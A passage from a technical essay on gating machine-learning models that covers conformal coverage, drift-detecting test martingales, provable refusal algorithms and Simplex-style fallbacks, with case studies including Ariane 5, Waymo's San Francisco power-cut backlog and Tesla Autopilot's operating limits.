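where *X*ₙ₊₁ is the new input, *Y*ₙ₊₁ its true label and *C* the reported set. In the example, *α* is 0.05. Statisticians call this probability coverage, but it has nothing to do with a gate's coverage, which is the share of inputs the gate accepts. "Conformal coverage" keeps the two apart.

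The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the 1,000 examples, including the new one, are equally probable in any order. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable. Under exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks, so it has a 95 percent chance of being among the 950 smallest. This holds for any network, although a poor one produces wide intervals.

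The 95 percent is an average over all inputs. Suppose that 90 percent of the calibration images show clear weather and 10 percent show rain, and that the intervals contain the true distance for 98 percent of the clear images but only 68 percent of the rainy ones. The average is 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 68 = 95 percent. If rain then makes up 60 percent of images, the average falls to 0.4 × 98 + 0.6 × 68 = 80 percent, even though the model, the intervals and the appearance of a rainy image have not changed.

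An engineer who expects the share of rainy images to change can calibrate separately for rain and clear weather, which gives 95 percent coverage in each, whatever the mix. Another option is to use weighted conformal prediction, which weights each calibration score by the new frequency of such inputs divided by the old. If rainy images go from 10 to 60 percent of inputs, each rainy score gets a weight of 0.6/0.1 = 6 and each clear one 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44. Both methods assume that rainy images are as difficult as they were during calibration.

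### Calibrating after the gate

A gate also changes the distribution, because the model acts only on the inputs the gate accepts. If the intervals miss on a share *α* of all inputs and the gate accepts a share *c*, all the misses could be among the accepted inputs, so the miss rate there can be as high as *α*/*c*. With *α* = 0.05, this maximum is 6.25 percent for a gate that accepts 80 percent of inputs and 50 percent for one that accepts 10 percent.

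Most gates do better than this worst case because they refuse difficult inputs. A gate that refused every rainy image in the example would raise conformal coverage to 98 percent, and the intervals would be wider than necessary. But some systems select the difficult inputs. For example, a system that used the ACAS Xu network only at short range would rely on it where it is least accurate. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns of the same problem when someone picks out "interesting" cases for follow-up.

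The remedy is to pass the calibration examples through the gate, discard those it rejects and calibrate on the rest. *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (2026) proves that the scores of the remaining examples and the score of a new accepted input are then independent draws from one distribution. The proof requires that the gate was fixed independently of the calibration examples, so an engineer who tunes the gate's threshold on some examples needs different ones for calibration.

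The method also needs enough labelled examples that pass the gate. For a target *β*, it needs at least *β*/(1 − *β*), which is 19 for 95 percent and 99 for 99 percent. With fewer, it can't set a finite threshold and has to abstain. If the gate accepts one input in ten, 990 labelled examples are needed to leave 99 on average.

Some gates accept an input based on how it compares with others, for example by accepting only the inputs with the day's 100 most confident answers. For these gates, filtering the calibration examples one by one is not enough. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) defines the appropriate guarantee as conformal coverage given that the input was selected. To achieve it, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* calibrates only on examples that remain exchangeable with the new input after accounting for the selection. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) jointly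 chooses one threshold for accepting inputs and another for the size of the answer sets, seeking the smallest average set size that meets targets for both acceptance and risk.

### Betting against exchangeability

Calibration fixes the guarantee at one point in time. To find out whether exchangeability still holds later, an engineer can run a conformal test martingale, which works like a gambler who bets that the data have changed. The version described by Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, has these steps:

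1. Give each new example a p-value, which is the share of all scores so far that are at least as large as its own, with ties broken at random. A small p-value means that the example is strange.
2. Before seeing the p-value *p*, choose a bet *ε* of −1, 0 or 1.
3. Multiply the current wealth, which starts at 1, by 1 + *ε*(*p* − 0.5).
4. Raise an alarm if the wealth reaches a threshold *c*.

With *ε* = −1, the gambler bets on small p-values. A p-value of 0.05 multiplies the wealth by 1.45, and one of 0.95 multiplies it by 0.55. Under exchangeability the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average factor is exactly 1 and no betting strategy can expect a profit. Ville's inequality turns this into a bound on false alarms:

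> Pr(the wealth ever reaches *c*) ≤ 1/*c*

If a gambler who starts with 1 had more than a 1 percent chance of ever reaching 100, stopping at 100 would give an expected wealth above 1, which is impossible in a fair game. An alarm that triggers when the wealth reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1 percent chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the system. Running a separate test at the 1 percent level every day would give a 63 percent chance of at least one false alarm within 100 days.

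If every p-value after a change is 0.05, the wealth passes 100 after 13 examples. Real changes are less clear-cut. Prinster and colleagues changed the relation between inputs and labels in three data sets and measured the average number of examples before an alarm, with the false-alarm probability set to 1 percent. They compared their test with an older one that tracks directly how often the prediction sets miss:

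| Data set | Test martingale | Tracking misses directly |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 115.8 | 536.6 |
| Bike sharing | 190.0 | 602.5 |
| Superconductors | 173.2 | 802.9 |

The martingale was 3.2 to 4.6 times faster, but the system still acts on more than a hundred inputs before anyone learns that its guarantee no longer holds. Each of those inputs also needs a label, because the score compares the prediction with the true value.

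A monitor can raise an alarm over a harmless change in the inputs. In one experiment, Prinster and colleagues shifted the medical data towards easier cases, so that conformal coverage rose above its 90 percent target, and an ordinary martingale still raised an alarm. Their own version, which weights the calibration scores to adapt to the new mix of inputs, did not. They also run a second martingale that uses only the inputs. If both of their martingales raise an alarm, the inputs have probably shifted too far for the weighting to adapt. If only the one that uses labels does, the relation between inputs and labels has probably changed.

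The weighted version has a weaker guarantee than the ordinary one. Earlier versions of the paper omitted an assumption, and the corrected paper gives a counterexample in which a gambler gains an average of 8.3 percent per round even though nothing has gone wrong. The test as implemented also reuses one calibration set for every new example, which makes the p-values depend on one another. The 1 percent bound then holds only if the calibration scores match their true distribution exactly. Over a long run, a calibration set that is too small may be enough to trigger an alarm.

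### Late changes and repeated alarms

A martingale can become slow to detect a change after a long period without one. A gambler who always bets *ε* = −1 multiplies the wealth by 1 on average under exchangeability, but the natural logarithm of the wealth falls by an average of about 0.045 per example. After 10,000 examples without a change, the wealth is typically around 10⁻¹⁹⁶. Each further example can multiply it by at most 1.5, so even the most extreme change would take more than 1,100 examples to trigger the alarm, compared with 12 at the start. Switching between bets reduces the problem.

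In *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) prove that the detection delay of a standard martingale can grow in proportion to the time *T* before the change. They instead start a new martingale at every time step and add them up with fixed weights, so that some carry no losses from before the change. The delay then grows only as (log *T*)/*K*, where *K* measures how different the distributions before and after the change are. If the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 shifts by 1.2, *K* is 0.72, and for *T* = 10,000 the formula gives a delay of about 13 examples. The formula describes the limit for large *T*, and a real detector needs more examples, but in their simulations a restarted test detected changes up to about 350 times faster than the standard one.

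An engineer can also control the average time between false alarms instead of the probability of ever having one. Prinster and colleagues set this average to at least 20,000 examples, and their detection delays fell to between 102 and 156 examples. But for a camera system that makes 20 decisions a second, 20,000 examples last less than 17 minutes, which is far too short a time between false alarms if each one stops the vehicle.

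Both kinds of test assume that the scores are exchangeable when nothing is wrong. Consecutive video frames break this assumption because they resemble each other, so a long tunnel can trigger an alarm on an ordinary drive. Taking frames from separate journeys avoids most of the problem. A model that keeps learning during use also changes its own scores. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines this difficulty.

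### Refusing inputs with a proof

A martingale reports that something has changed but doesn't identify which inputs the model can still handle. Goldwasser and colleagues designed an algorithm, Rejectron, that does this with a proof. It needs labelled training examples from a distribution *P* and a batch of unlabelled inputs from use, which may follow any other distribution *Q*:

1. Train a classifier *h* on the labelled examples.
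2. Search the same class of functions for another classifier that agrees with *h* on the training examples but disagrees with it on as many accepted inputs from use as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a share *ε* of the batch, refuse all inputs on which they disagree, and repeat step 2.
4. Otherwise, stop and accept the rest.

The proof assumes that the true labelling function *f* belongs to the class and is the same in training and in use. Since *f* agrees with *h* on every training example, it is one of the candidates in step 2. If *h* were still wrong on more than a share *ε* of the batch, *f* would disagree with *h* that often, and the algorithm would not have stopped. Each round refuses more than a share *ε* of the batch, so there are at most 1/*ε* rounds.

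The theorem limits the residual hazard in use to 2*ε*\* and the refusal rate on inputs from *P* to *ε*\*, except with a small probability *δ*, where

> *ε*\* = √(8*d* ln(2*n*)/*n*) + 8 ln(16/*δ*)/*n*

Here *n* is the number of training examples and also the number of inputs from use, and *d* is the VC dimension, a measure of how complex the class is. For halfspaces, which split the inputs with a flat boundary, *d* is the number of input variables plus one. With ten variables, a million examples and *δ* = 0.01, the residual hazard is at most 7.2 percent and the refusal rate on familiar inputs is at most 3.6 percent. With 10,000 examples, the limits are 60 and 30 percent, which are too high to be useful. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some classes need about this many examples, so a better algorithm couldn't improve the bound much in general.

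No such limit exists for refusals once the system is in use, because *Q* may consist entirely of inputs that nobody could label from the training data. The refusal rate on *Q* can exceed the rate on *P* by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. If 30 percent of inputs come from new conditions and the rest are as before, the gate may refuse up to 33.6 percent of inputs.

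Rejectron can detect the repeated letters because it receives the whole batch before it decides. This works for a service that can delay its answers or review them at the end of the day, but a braking controller can't wait for another million images before it acts.

Label noise weakens the guarantee considerably. If the best classifier in the class is wrong on 1 percent of inputs, no algorithm can guarantee that both the residual hazard and the refusal rate on familiar inputs are below 3.5 percent.

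The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. Each search in step 2 requires finding the classifier with the fewest errors on an artificial data set, which is NP-hard even for very simple classes. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) shows that the task is equivalent to reliable agnostic learning, an older problem that is also hard for very simple classes. For an AND of several conditions, the task is at least as hard as learning DNF formulas (an OR of ANDs) from arbitrary data, for which no efficient algorithm was known as of May 2026.

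In the group's experiments, a much simpler method was enough. They trained a classifier to distinguish training letters from letters encountered in use, and refused any that clearly looked like they came from use rather than training. This kept both errors and needless refusals low, but the theorem does not cover the simplified version.

### Rejecting a whole batch

A learner that may reject only the batch as a whole has an easier task. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) sets two conditions for such a learner. If it accepts the batch, its classifier must have an error of at most *ε* on the distribution in use. It must accept if the inputs in training and in use have the same distribution, but it may reject the batch after a harmless shift. Each condition may fail with a small probability *δ*.

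The general method compares moments, which are averages of products of inputs, such as the average of *x*₁² or of *x*₁*x*₂. It rejects the batch if any moment up to degree *k* differs noticeably from its value under the training distribution. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree *k* to the training labels and classifies by its sign. This works for functions that always lie between two polynomials of degree *k* that are close to each other. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the moments match, polynomials that are close on the training distribution therefore stay close in use.

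With 100 inputs there are about 4.6 million moments up to degree 4, which a computer can handle. A small colour photograph has 3,072 input values, which give about 3.7 trillion moments.

Later work returned to refusing individual inputs, this time using the polynomial approach. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gave the first efficient algorithms for this that don't rely on the hard search in Rejectron. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) extended them to more classes. For each predicted label, its method searches for a polynomial whose average over the inputs given that label is much larger in use than in training. It then refuses the inputs where the polynomial is largest and repeats the search.

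The table gives some of the main results, with *d* now the number of inputs and *s* the size of the tree or formula:

| Source | What it refuses | Function class | Training inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | single inputs | any with finite VC dimension | any | depends on an NP-hard search |
| Klivans and colleagues (2023) | whole batch | halfspaces through the origin | log-concave | polynomial in *d*/*ε* |
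| Klivans and colleagues (2023) | whole batch | all halfspaces, no label noise | Gaussian | *d* to the power O(log 1/*ε*) |
| Klivans and colleagues (2023) | whole batch | decision trees | uniform bits | *d* to the power O(log(*s*/*ε*)) |
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues | single inputs | combinations of a fixed number of halfspaces | log-concave | polynomial in *d* |
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues | single inputs | DNF formulas | uniform bits | *d* to the power O(log² *s*) |

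Log-concave distributions include the Gaussian. The last two rows hold for a fixed error and refusal rate. None of the results in the table restricts the inputs in use, but all except the first require the training inputs to follow a known, well-behaved distribution. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) adds an efficient algorithm for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, again under conditions on the training inputs. None of these results covers a deep network trained on photographs.

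The condition on training inputs is necessary. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that without it, rejecting batches is as hard as refusing single inputs. A learner that rejects a batch has detected some difference between training and use. By applying the learner repeatedly to parts of the input space, they turn this weak signal into a decision about each input. An efficient learner for batches would therefore also solve the harder problem, even for halfspaces. They also show that if the learner can request labels for inputs of its choice before it receives the batch, it can learn halfspaces efficiently for any training distribution, with refusals of single inputs.

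### Why a changed relation needs new labels

All these proofs assume some link between the labels in training and in use. With noisy labels, the usual measure of that link is

> *λ* = the smallest value of (error in training + error in use) for any one classifier in the class

If a fifth of the inputs have changed labels, every classifier is wrong about each of those inputs either in training or in use, so *λ* is at least 0.2. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan guarantee an error of at most a constant times *λ*, plus *ε*, and prove that no learner can avoid the dependence on *λ*. In *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Stavropoulos (2026) later removed another term from the bound, the best achievable training error, but *λ* remains. He notes that *λ* cannot generally be estimated without labels for inputs seen in use.

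Suppose the inputs keep the same distribution while the correct label of every input flips. A monitor that receives only inputs, and perhaps the model's outputs, gets the same data as if nothing had changed. If its false-alarm probability is 1 percent, its probability of detecting the change is also 1 percent. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a new microbial strain that is especially severe in children. The patients' records look the same as before, but the risk the model should predict is different.

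Even when the inputs do change, they don't determine the new error rate. Suppose a certain sign appears on 80 percent of scans from ill patients and 10 percent of scans from healthy ones. Half the patients in the labelled data are ill, and the model calls a patient ill if the sign is present, so it is wrong 15 percent of the time. In use, the share of scans with the sign rises from 45 to 66 percent. This has at least two possible explanations:

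- Illness has become more common, but it produces the sign as often as before. Then 80 percent of patients are ill, and the error rate is 18 percent.
- Scans with the sign have become more common, but the sign is as reliable as before. Then the error rate is 13.5 percent.

The labelled data and the new scans are identical in both cases, so no calculation on them can show whether the model has become worse or better. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves more generally that no method can estimate accuracy after a shift without assumptions about the kind of shift. Such an assumption makes unlabelled data useful again. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) shows that if each label still produces the same distribution of inputs, any change in the inputs must come from a change in how common the labels are. A doctor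 who knows that the illness still produces the sign as often as before can therefore rule out the second explanation.

In other cases the operator has to pay for labels, for example by having people check a random sample of the accepted inputs. The shortest delay that Prinster and colleagues measured for their martingale at the 1 percent level was about 116 labelled examples. If people check one input in 100, even that delay corresponds to about 11,600 accepted inputs.

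## Deciding what happens after a refusal

When the gate refuses an input, the fallback often has to act in bad conditions and with little time left.

### What a fallback must satisfy

Besides satisfying *P* on every refused input, as the proof for gated systems requires, a fallback must take effect before the system violates *P*. The usual candidates compare as follows:

| Fallback | Does it satisfy *P* on refused inputs? | Does it act in time? |
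|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Yes, if it holds a right answer for each of them | Almost always |
| Simple controller | Only in states from which it can still recover | Only if the gate refuses early enough |
| Person | Nobody can prove it, but developers can measure error rates | Only if someone is free and paying attention |
| Safe stop | Only where standing still is safe | Only if there is room to stop |

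The lookup table that the ACAS Xu networks approximate is a good fallback for failed boxes because it covers all of them. But the gate also refuses missing readings and readings beyond the edge of the grid, for which the table has no entry. A simple controller that uses the same broken sensor has the same problem. In these cases, the fallback needs either another sensor or an action that requires no reading, such as braking.

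Stopping is a better fallback for a car than for an aircraft, but even a car shouldn't stop on a railway crossing. If *P* covers only collisions, a stop can provably satisfy it and still block an ambulance.

### The Simplex architecture

*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) describes a standard way to combine a complex component with a simple one. The design, called Simplex, switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one (Crenshaw, 2008). The combined system has the features of the first and the safety of the second.

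Sorting a list is an easy example. A fast but untrusted program sorts the list, and a checker tests whether the result is in order and contains the same items as the original. If the test fails or the program takes too long, a slow program with a correctness proof sorts the original list instead. The final answer is right however bad the fast program is. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's paper, summarises the principle that reliability comes from a simple, dependable core rather than from many different components.

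A controller is harder to protect than a sorting program because its actions have physical effects that nobody can undo. Switching to a better controller doesn't help after a drone has hit a fence, so Simplex has to switch while recovery is still possible.

Let *R* be the set of states from which the fallback can keep the system safe from then on. The rule is:

> Let the model act only if every state it could bring about by the next check is in *R*.

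If the system starts in *R*, it is still in *R* at every check, so the fallback always takes over from a state it can handle. This argument needs no certificate for the model, because it allows for the model's worst possible action. A certificate is still useful because it rules out some actions the model could take, so the gate can accept more states.

### How far inside the boundary to refuse

If the state can move by at most *v* per step, and the fallback needs *k* steps to stop any movement towards a boundary the system must not cross, then the state can move by at most *kv* during recovery. The fallback therefore has to take over while the state is still at least *kv* from the boundary.

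The gate's threshold must be larger than *kv* because a state that the gate has just accepted can move by another *v* before the next check. The threshold therefore has to be (*k* + 1)*v*. If the measured distance can be wrong by up to *e*, the engineer adds *e* to the threshold.

For example, a drone that must not cross a fence might make 10 decisions a second and fly at up to 5 metres per second, so *v* is 0.5 metres. If the fallback brings it to a hover in 1.2 seconds, *k* is 12 and *kv* is 6 metres. With a position error of up to 0.5 metres, the threshold is 7 metres. The gate then lets the model fly over 74 percent of a fenced field 100 metres square, but only 9 percent of a fenced yard 20 metres square.

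The *kv* rule is safe but stricter than necessary here, because it assumes that the drone keeps flying at top speed while it brakes. If the drone slows down evenly, it covers only 3 metres, so the threshold falls to 4 metres and the model can use 36 percent of the yard. A gate that also measures speed can let a slow drone fly even closer. Each gain depends on another assumption, for example about how well the drone brakes in wind.

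If the system instead relies on a remote pilot who needs 5 seconds to react before the same braking begins, the drone can travel another 25 metres, and the threshold rises to 29 metres. The model could then use 18 percent of the field and none of the yard.

### Switching back and forth

With a single threshold, control can alternate rapidly between the model and the fallback. At 3.9 metres from the fence, the gate refuses and the fallback moves the drone inwards. At 4.1 metres, the gate accepts again, and the model flies the drone back towards the fence if its target lies near there. The drone could switch controllers at every decision, which is 10 times a second. This can wear out motors, and it undermines the estimate of *k*, which is based on an uninterrupted recovery. Switching between two controllers can also make a system unstable even if each controller is stable on its own.

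The usual remedy is hysteresis, which adds a second threshold for returning control. The gate refuses below 4 metres but hands control back only above 6 metres. The drone needs at least four steps to cover the 2 metres between the thresholds each way, so a full cycle takes at least 0.8 seconds. An engineer can also require the fallback to stay in control for a minimum time. Both remedies only add refusals, so they cannot make a sound gate unsound.

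The fallback must also provide a way out of the refused area. A drone that only hovers at 3 metres will never get back above 6 metres, so it needs either a retreat manoeuvre or someone to move it.

### Checking a short way ahead

For a drone and a fence, engineers can work out the threshold by hand. In more complex systems they often train a network to mark the border of the safe states. The network is a barrier function *B*, which assigns a number to every state and must meet three conditions:

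1. *B* is zero or more in every starting state.
2. *B* is negative in every unsafe state.
3. While *B* is zero or more, it may fall only at a limited rate, and this rate shrinks to zero as *B* approaches zero.

A system that meets these conditions can never reach an unsafe state. Researchers call such networks "neural certificates", but a network does not prove the system safe until someone has verified that the conditions hold for all states, which can take too long.

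*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes a monitor that verifies only the states the system could reach soon. At each step, the monitor uses a model of the system and the limits on its control commands to compute a region that contains every state reachable within the lookahead time. It doesn't need access to the controller. If the region contains an unsafe state, the monitor checks the barrier conditions on the part of the border inside the region. If they fail anywhere there, the fallback takes over.

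The lookahead has to be 2*ε* + *h*, where *ε* is the time between readings and *h* is the time the fallback needs. If *ε* is 0.1 seconds and *h* is 3.8 seconds, the lookahead is 4 seconds. A check that starts at time 0 then covers the system up to 4 seconds. Its verdict arrives by 0.1 seconds, and the next check's verdict arrives by 0.2 seconds. If the second verdict is bad, the first check still covers the remaining 3.8 seconds, which is the time the fallback needs. One of the two extra intervals corresponds to the extra step in the drone's threshold, and the other allows time to compute the answer.

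The group proved that a positive verdict guarantees the barrier conditions along the system's actual path for the next *h* seconds. The proof requires that someone has checked the first stretch in advance, that the computed region contains all reachable states, and that every check finishes within *ε*.

They tested the monitor on a simulated satellite approaching another, with a state of six numbers and 0.1 seconds between control commands. They compared it with a tool that tries to verify the barrier function for all states, using 323 random starting states:

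| Barrier network | Check of all states | Runs flagged, 4 s lookahead | 12 s | 20 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 neurons | proved in 50 s | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 layers of 8 neurons | proved in 253 s | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 layers of 16 neurons | no result after 2 hours | 5 | 63 | 164 |
| 16 layers of 16 neurons | failed after 6 s | 5 | 68 | 181 |

(For the third network, the published numbers of flagged and unflagged runs don't add up to 323 at the longer lookaheads.)

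The full check was inconclusive for the network, but the monitor found faults in it. When the lookahead was short, the monitor also let most runs continue with a faulty barrier function, because the satellite never came near the faulty parts. With the largest network, the share of flagged runs rose from 1.5 percent with a 4-second lookahead to 56 percent with a 20-second lookahead. Speeding up the fallback is one way to reduce refusals, because a faster fallback needs a shorter lookahead.

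A check took less than 16 milliseconds on average, well below the 100 available. But the proof holds only if every check finishes in time, which an average can't establish. The group warns that checks may slow down near the border of the safe region, where a late verdict is most dangerous. They also note that a fallback may not be able to save a system already very close to the border.

If a monitor's verdict stays negative after the first violation, it can't switch back and forth between positive and negative. The operator then has to decide when the model may resume.

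### When the backup has the same fault

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the units that measured the rocket's attitude and movement. Their software came from Ariane 4. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so one value grew too large for the software to convert to an integer.

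The software detected the error. Its specification required the unit to report any such error, store the details and shut down its processor. A backup unit was running the same software and measuring the same flight, so both units shut down at almost the same time. Restarting one wasn't feasible because recalculating the rocket's attitude in flight was too difficult.

The board attributed this design to a habit of planning only for random hardware failures. An identical spare will probably work if a component breaks at random, but it will fail too if an input caused the failure. The shutdown disabled what the board called "two still healthy critical units of equipment", which it suggested could have kept sending their best estimates of the attitude instead. The value that caused the shutdown belonged to a calculation that served no purpose after lift-off on Ariane 5.

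Engineers had found seven variables at risk of this error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected because they believed the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. Nobody tested the units with the Ariane 5 flight path, although the board found that a ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the fault. For a gated system, the equivalent test is to run the fallback on inputs that the gate refuses.

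### When a person has to take over

In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand to study a system that screens photographs for diabetic eye disease. The system grades only photographs above a quality threshold, which was hard to meet in real clinics. According to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*, poor lighting made some photographs ungradable, which frustrated users and raised concerns about patients' time, costs and travel.

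Refusing a bad photograph is sensible, since the model might miss a disease in it. But the refusal shifts the work to a specialist and burdens the patient. Bad lighting in a room affects every patient photographed there, so some clinics will have far more refusals than others.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later study in Thailand, reports that 31.5 percent of 7,651 patients needed a referral because of eye disease, an ungradable image or poor eyesight. Clinics therefore have to plan for patients whose images the model refuses as well as those in whom it finds disease. Specialists also checked every image in the study as a safety measure. This helps to catch the model's mistakes on accepted images, but it requires enough specialists to review all patients.

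### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car first requests confirmation from a remote assistant and waits for a reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog.

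Waymo (2026) gives the timeline in a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission. Lights started failing around noon and caused few problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. In more than 96 percent of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

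According to the city's transport authority, SFCTA, stopped cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one that caused the power cut. The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing that city staff called Waymo's emergency line 31 times and that one caller was on hold for 53 minutes. The line for reporting blocked roads was thus overloaded at the same time as the assistants who could clear those roads.

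Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waiting at a dark junction is a reasonable fallback for one car, but it doesn't work when hundreds of cars are waiting for the same few people.

### Planning for the worst hour

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants are on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Whether that is enough depends on how often cars request help and how long assistants spend on each request. Axios's *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies that answered a senator's questions disclosed how often assistants intervene. The rates below are therefore invented.

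Suppose each car in a fleet of 3,000 asks for help once an hour and each request takes an assistant one minute. The fleet then makes 50 requests a minute, which 70 assistants can handle. A power cut then makes 800 of the cars ask once every 10 minutes. Those cars make 80 requests a minute and the other 2,200 make about 37, a total of 117. The queue initially grows by 47 cars a minute. If this lasts for one hour, the average over the day is still only 53 requests a minute, so a planner who used the daily average would expect 70 assistants to be enough.

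Refusals that occur independently are much easier to plan for. If each of 800 cars needed help 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, an average of 8 would need it at once, and more than 20 would need it only about 0.01 percent of the time. A power cut, fog or a software update affects many cars at once, so this calculation doesn't apply. Refusal rates measured on a test set, like those for the landing images, are averages, so they don't give the rate in the worst hour either.

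In the example, the operator could have 117 assistants available, plus some reserve, or, with only 70, keep the number of cars in the affected area below 240. It could also choose a fallback that doesn't depend on a shared resource, such as having each car park outside the traffic lane without asking anyone.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, so that staff can react sooner. Waymo can also mark an area as having a power cut, which reduces how often cars there request confirmation. This second change makes the gate more permissive, so its safety depends on how well the cars handle dark lights on their own.

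In May 2026, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo for its procedures during major disruptions. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that they approved the company's expansion on 14 August. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stopped cars could block its buses and trams, citing the power cut. The staff rejected the objection as outside the scope of their review, noting that the Department of Motor Vehicles is responsible for safe driving on public roads.

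### A limit without a gate

A manufacturer can avoid the drawbacks of refusal by stating the operating limits in the manual and leaving the driver to observe them. Tesla did this with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. Tesla had warned owners not to use Autopilot on roads like the one in Florida where a fatal crash happened in 2016, but the software allowed automated steering there at up to 90 miles an hour, according to BloombergNEF. The chairman of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash, said that Tesla had let the driver use the system outside the environment it was designed for, as quoted by Fortune (2017).

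The NTSB can only make recommendations. In 2017 it recommended that carmakers make systems like Autopilot unavailable on unsuitable roads. Krisher (2021) reported in *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate* that Tesla had still not responded four years later.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can press for a recall. Its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a role. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot checked driver engagement too weakly for a system that drivers could use so freely. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars for a software update. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 98.8 percent of them had received it by late January 2026.

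After 20 crashes involving updated cars, NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) opened a new inquiry into whether the update is enough. The inquiry includes use of the system in environments it isn't designed for. NHTSA also noted that owners must opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers can easily reverse that part. The inquiry appears to be still open in late 2026.

Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, does have a form of gate, meant to detect poor visibility and alert the driver. In March 2026, NHTSA escalated an investigation covering 3.2 million cars and nine crashes in conditions such as fog and glare (Associated Press, *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature*, 2026). In crashes that NHTSA (2026) reviewed, the system either didn't detect that its vision had degraded or alerted drivers too late for them to react. Tesla has told NHTSA that newer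 software would have prevented three of the nine crashes.

At 30 metres per second, a driver who needs 3 seconds to take over travels 90 metres before braking. If fog limits the cameras' range to 60 metres, an alert triggered by an obstacle always comes too late. The gate therefore has to refuse foggy input and alert the driver without waiting for an obstacle to appear.

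## Finding the violated assumptions that an input gate cannot see

A fallback helps only if something triggers it. In the braking example, a false reading of 20 metres per second got past the gate, so the fallback never started. Any other gate that received only the reported speed would have the same problem.

### Why no gate can separate some situations

Write *s* for a complete situation, which includes the true state of the world, the software, the hardware and the purpose for which someone uses the model's answer. Let *o(s)* be everything the gate observes in that situation. The gate's decision is *g(o(s))*, so

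> if *o(s₁)* = *o(s₂)*, then *g(o(s₁))* = *g(o(s₂))*.

If two situations *s₁* and *s₂* give a deterministic gate the same input, it must accept both or refuse both. Suppose an assumption of the certificate holds in *s₁* but not in *s₂*. Accepting both lets the model act in *s₂* without a valid guarantee, while refusing both needlessly refuses *s₁*. A gate that decides at random must accept both with the same probability *q*, so its chance of wrongly accepting *s₂* (*q*) and its chance of needlessly refusing *s₁* (1 − *q*) always add up to 1.

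This argument applies however the gate works, so a larger network or more training data can't help. It also applies to a gate with memory, because *o(s)* can stand for the gate's whole history of observations. The gate needs an additional signal to tell the two situations apart.

In practice the gate has to accept a reading of 20. If one in 100,000 such readings is false, refusing them all would send 99,999 correct readings to the fallback for every false one. The gate is still sound in the sense used so far, since 20 lies inside the verified region.

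The table sorts common violations by what could reveal them:

| Revealed by | Assumption | Example of a violation | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input | The input lies in the verified region | A speed of 34 when the proof stops at 30 | Range check or box lookup |
| One input, usually | Angles are in radians | A reading of 90 | Range check |
| More signals | The reading is true | A sensor reports 20 in a car travelling at 34 | Second sensor |
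| More signals | The vehicle behaves as modelled | Ice lengthens the stopping distance | Monitor of the dynamics |
| More signals | Inputs follow the sampled distribution | A rainy week | Test on many inputs |
| More signals | Unmeasured quantities have their assumed values | An aircraft flies at four times the assumed speed | Extra sensor with its own range check |
| More signals | Distances are in feet | 3,000 metres arrives as "3,000" | Unit label or second sensor |
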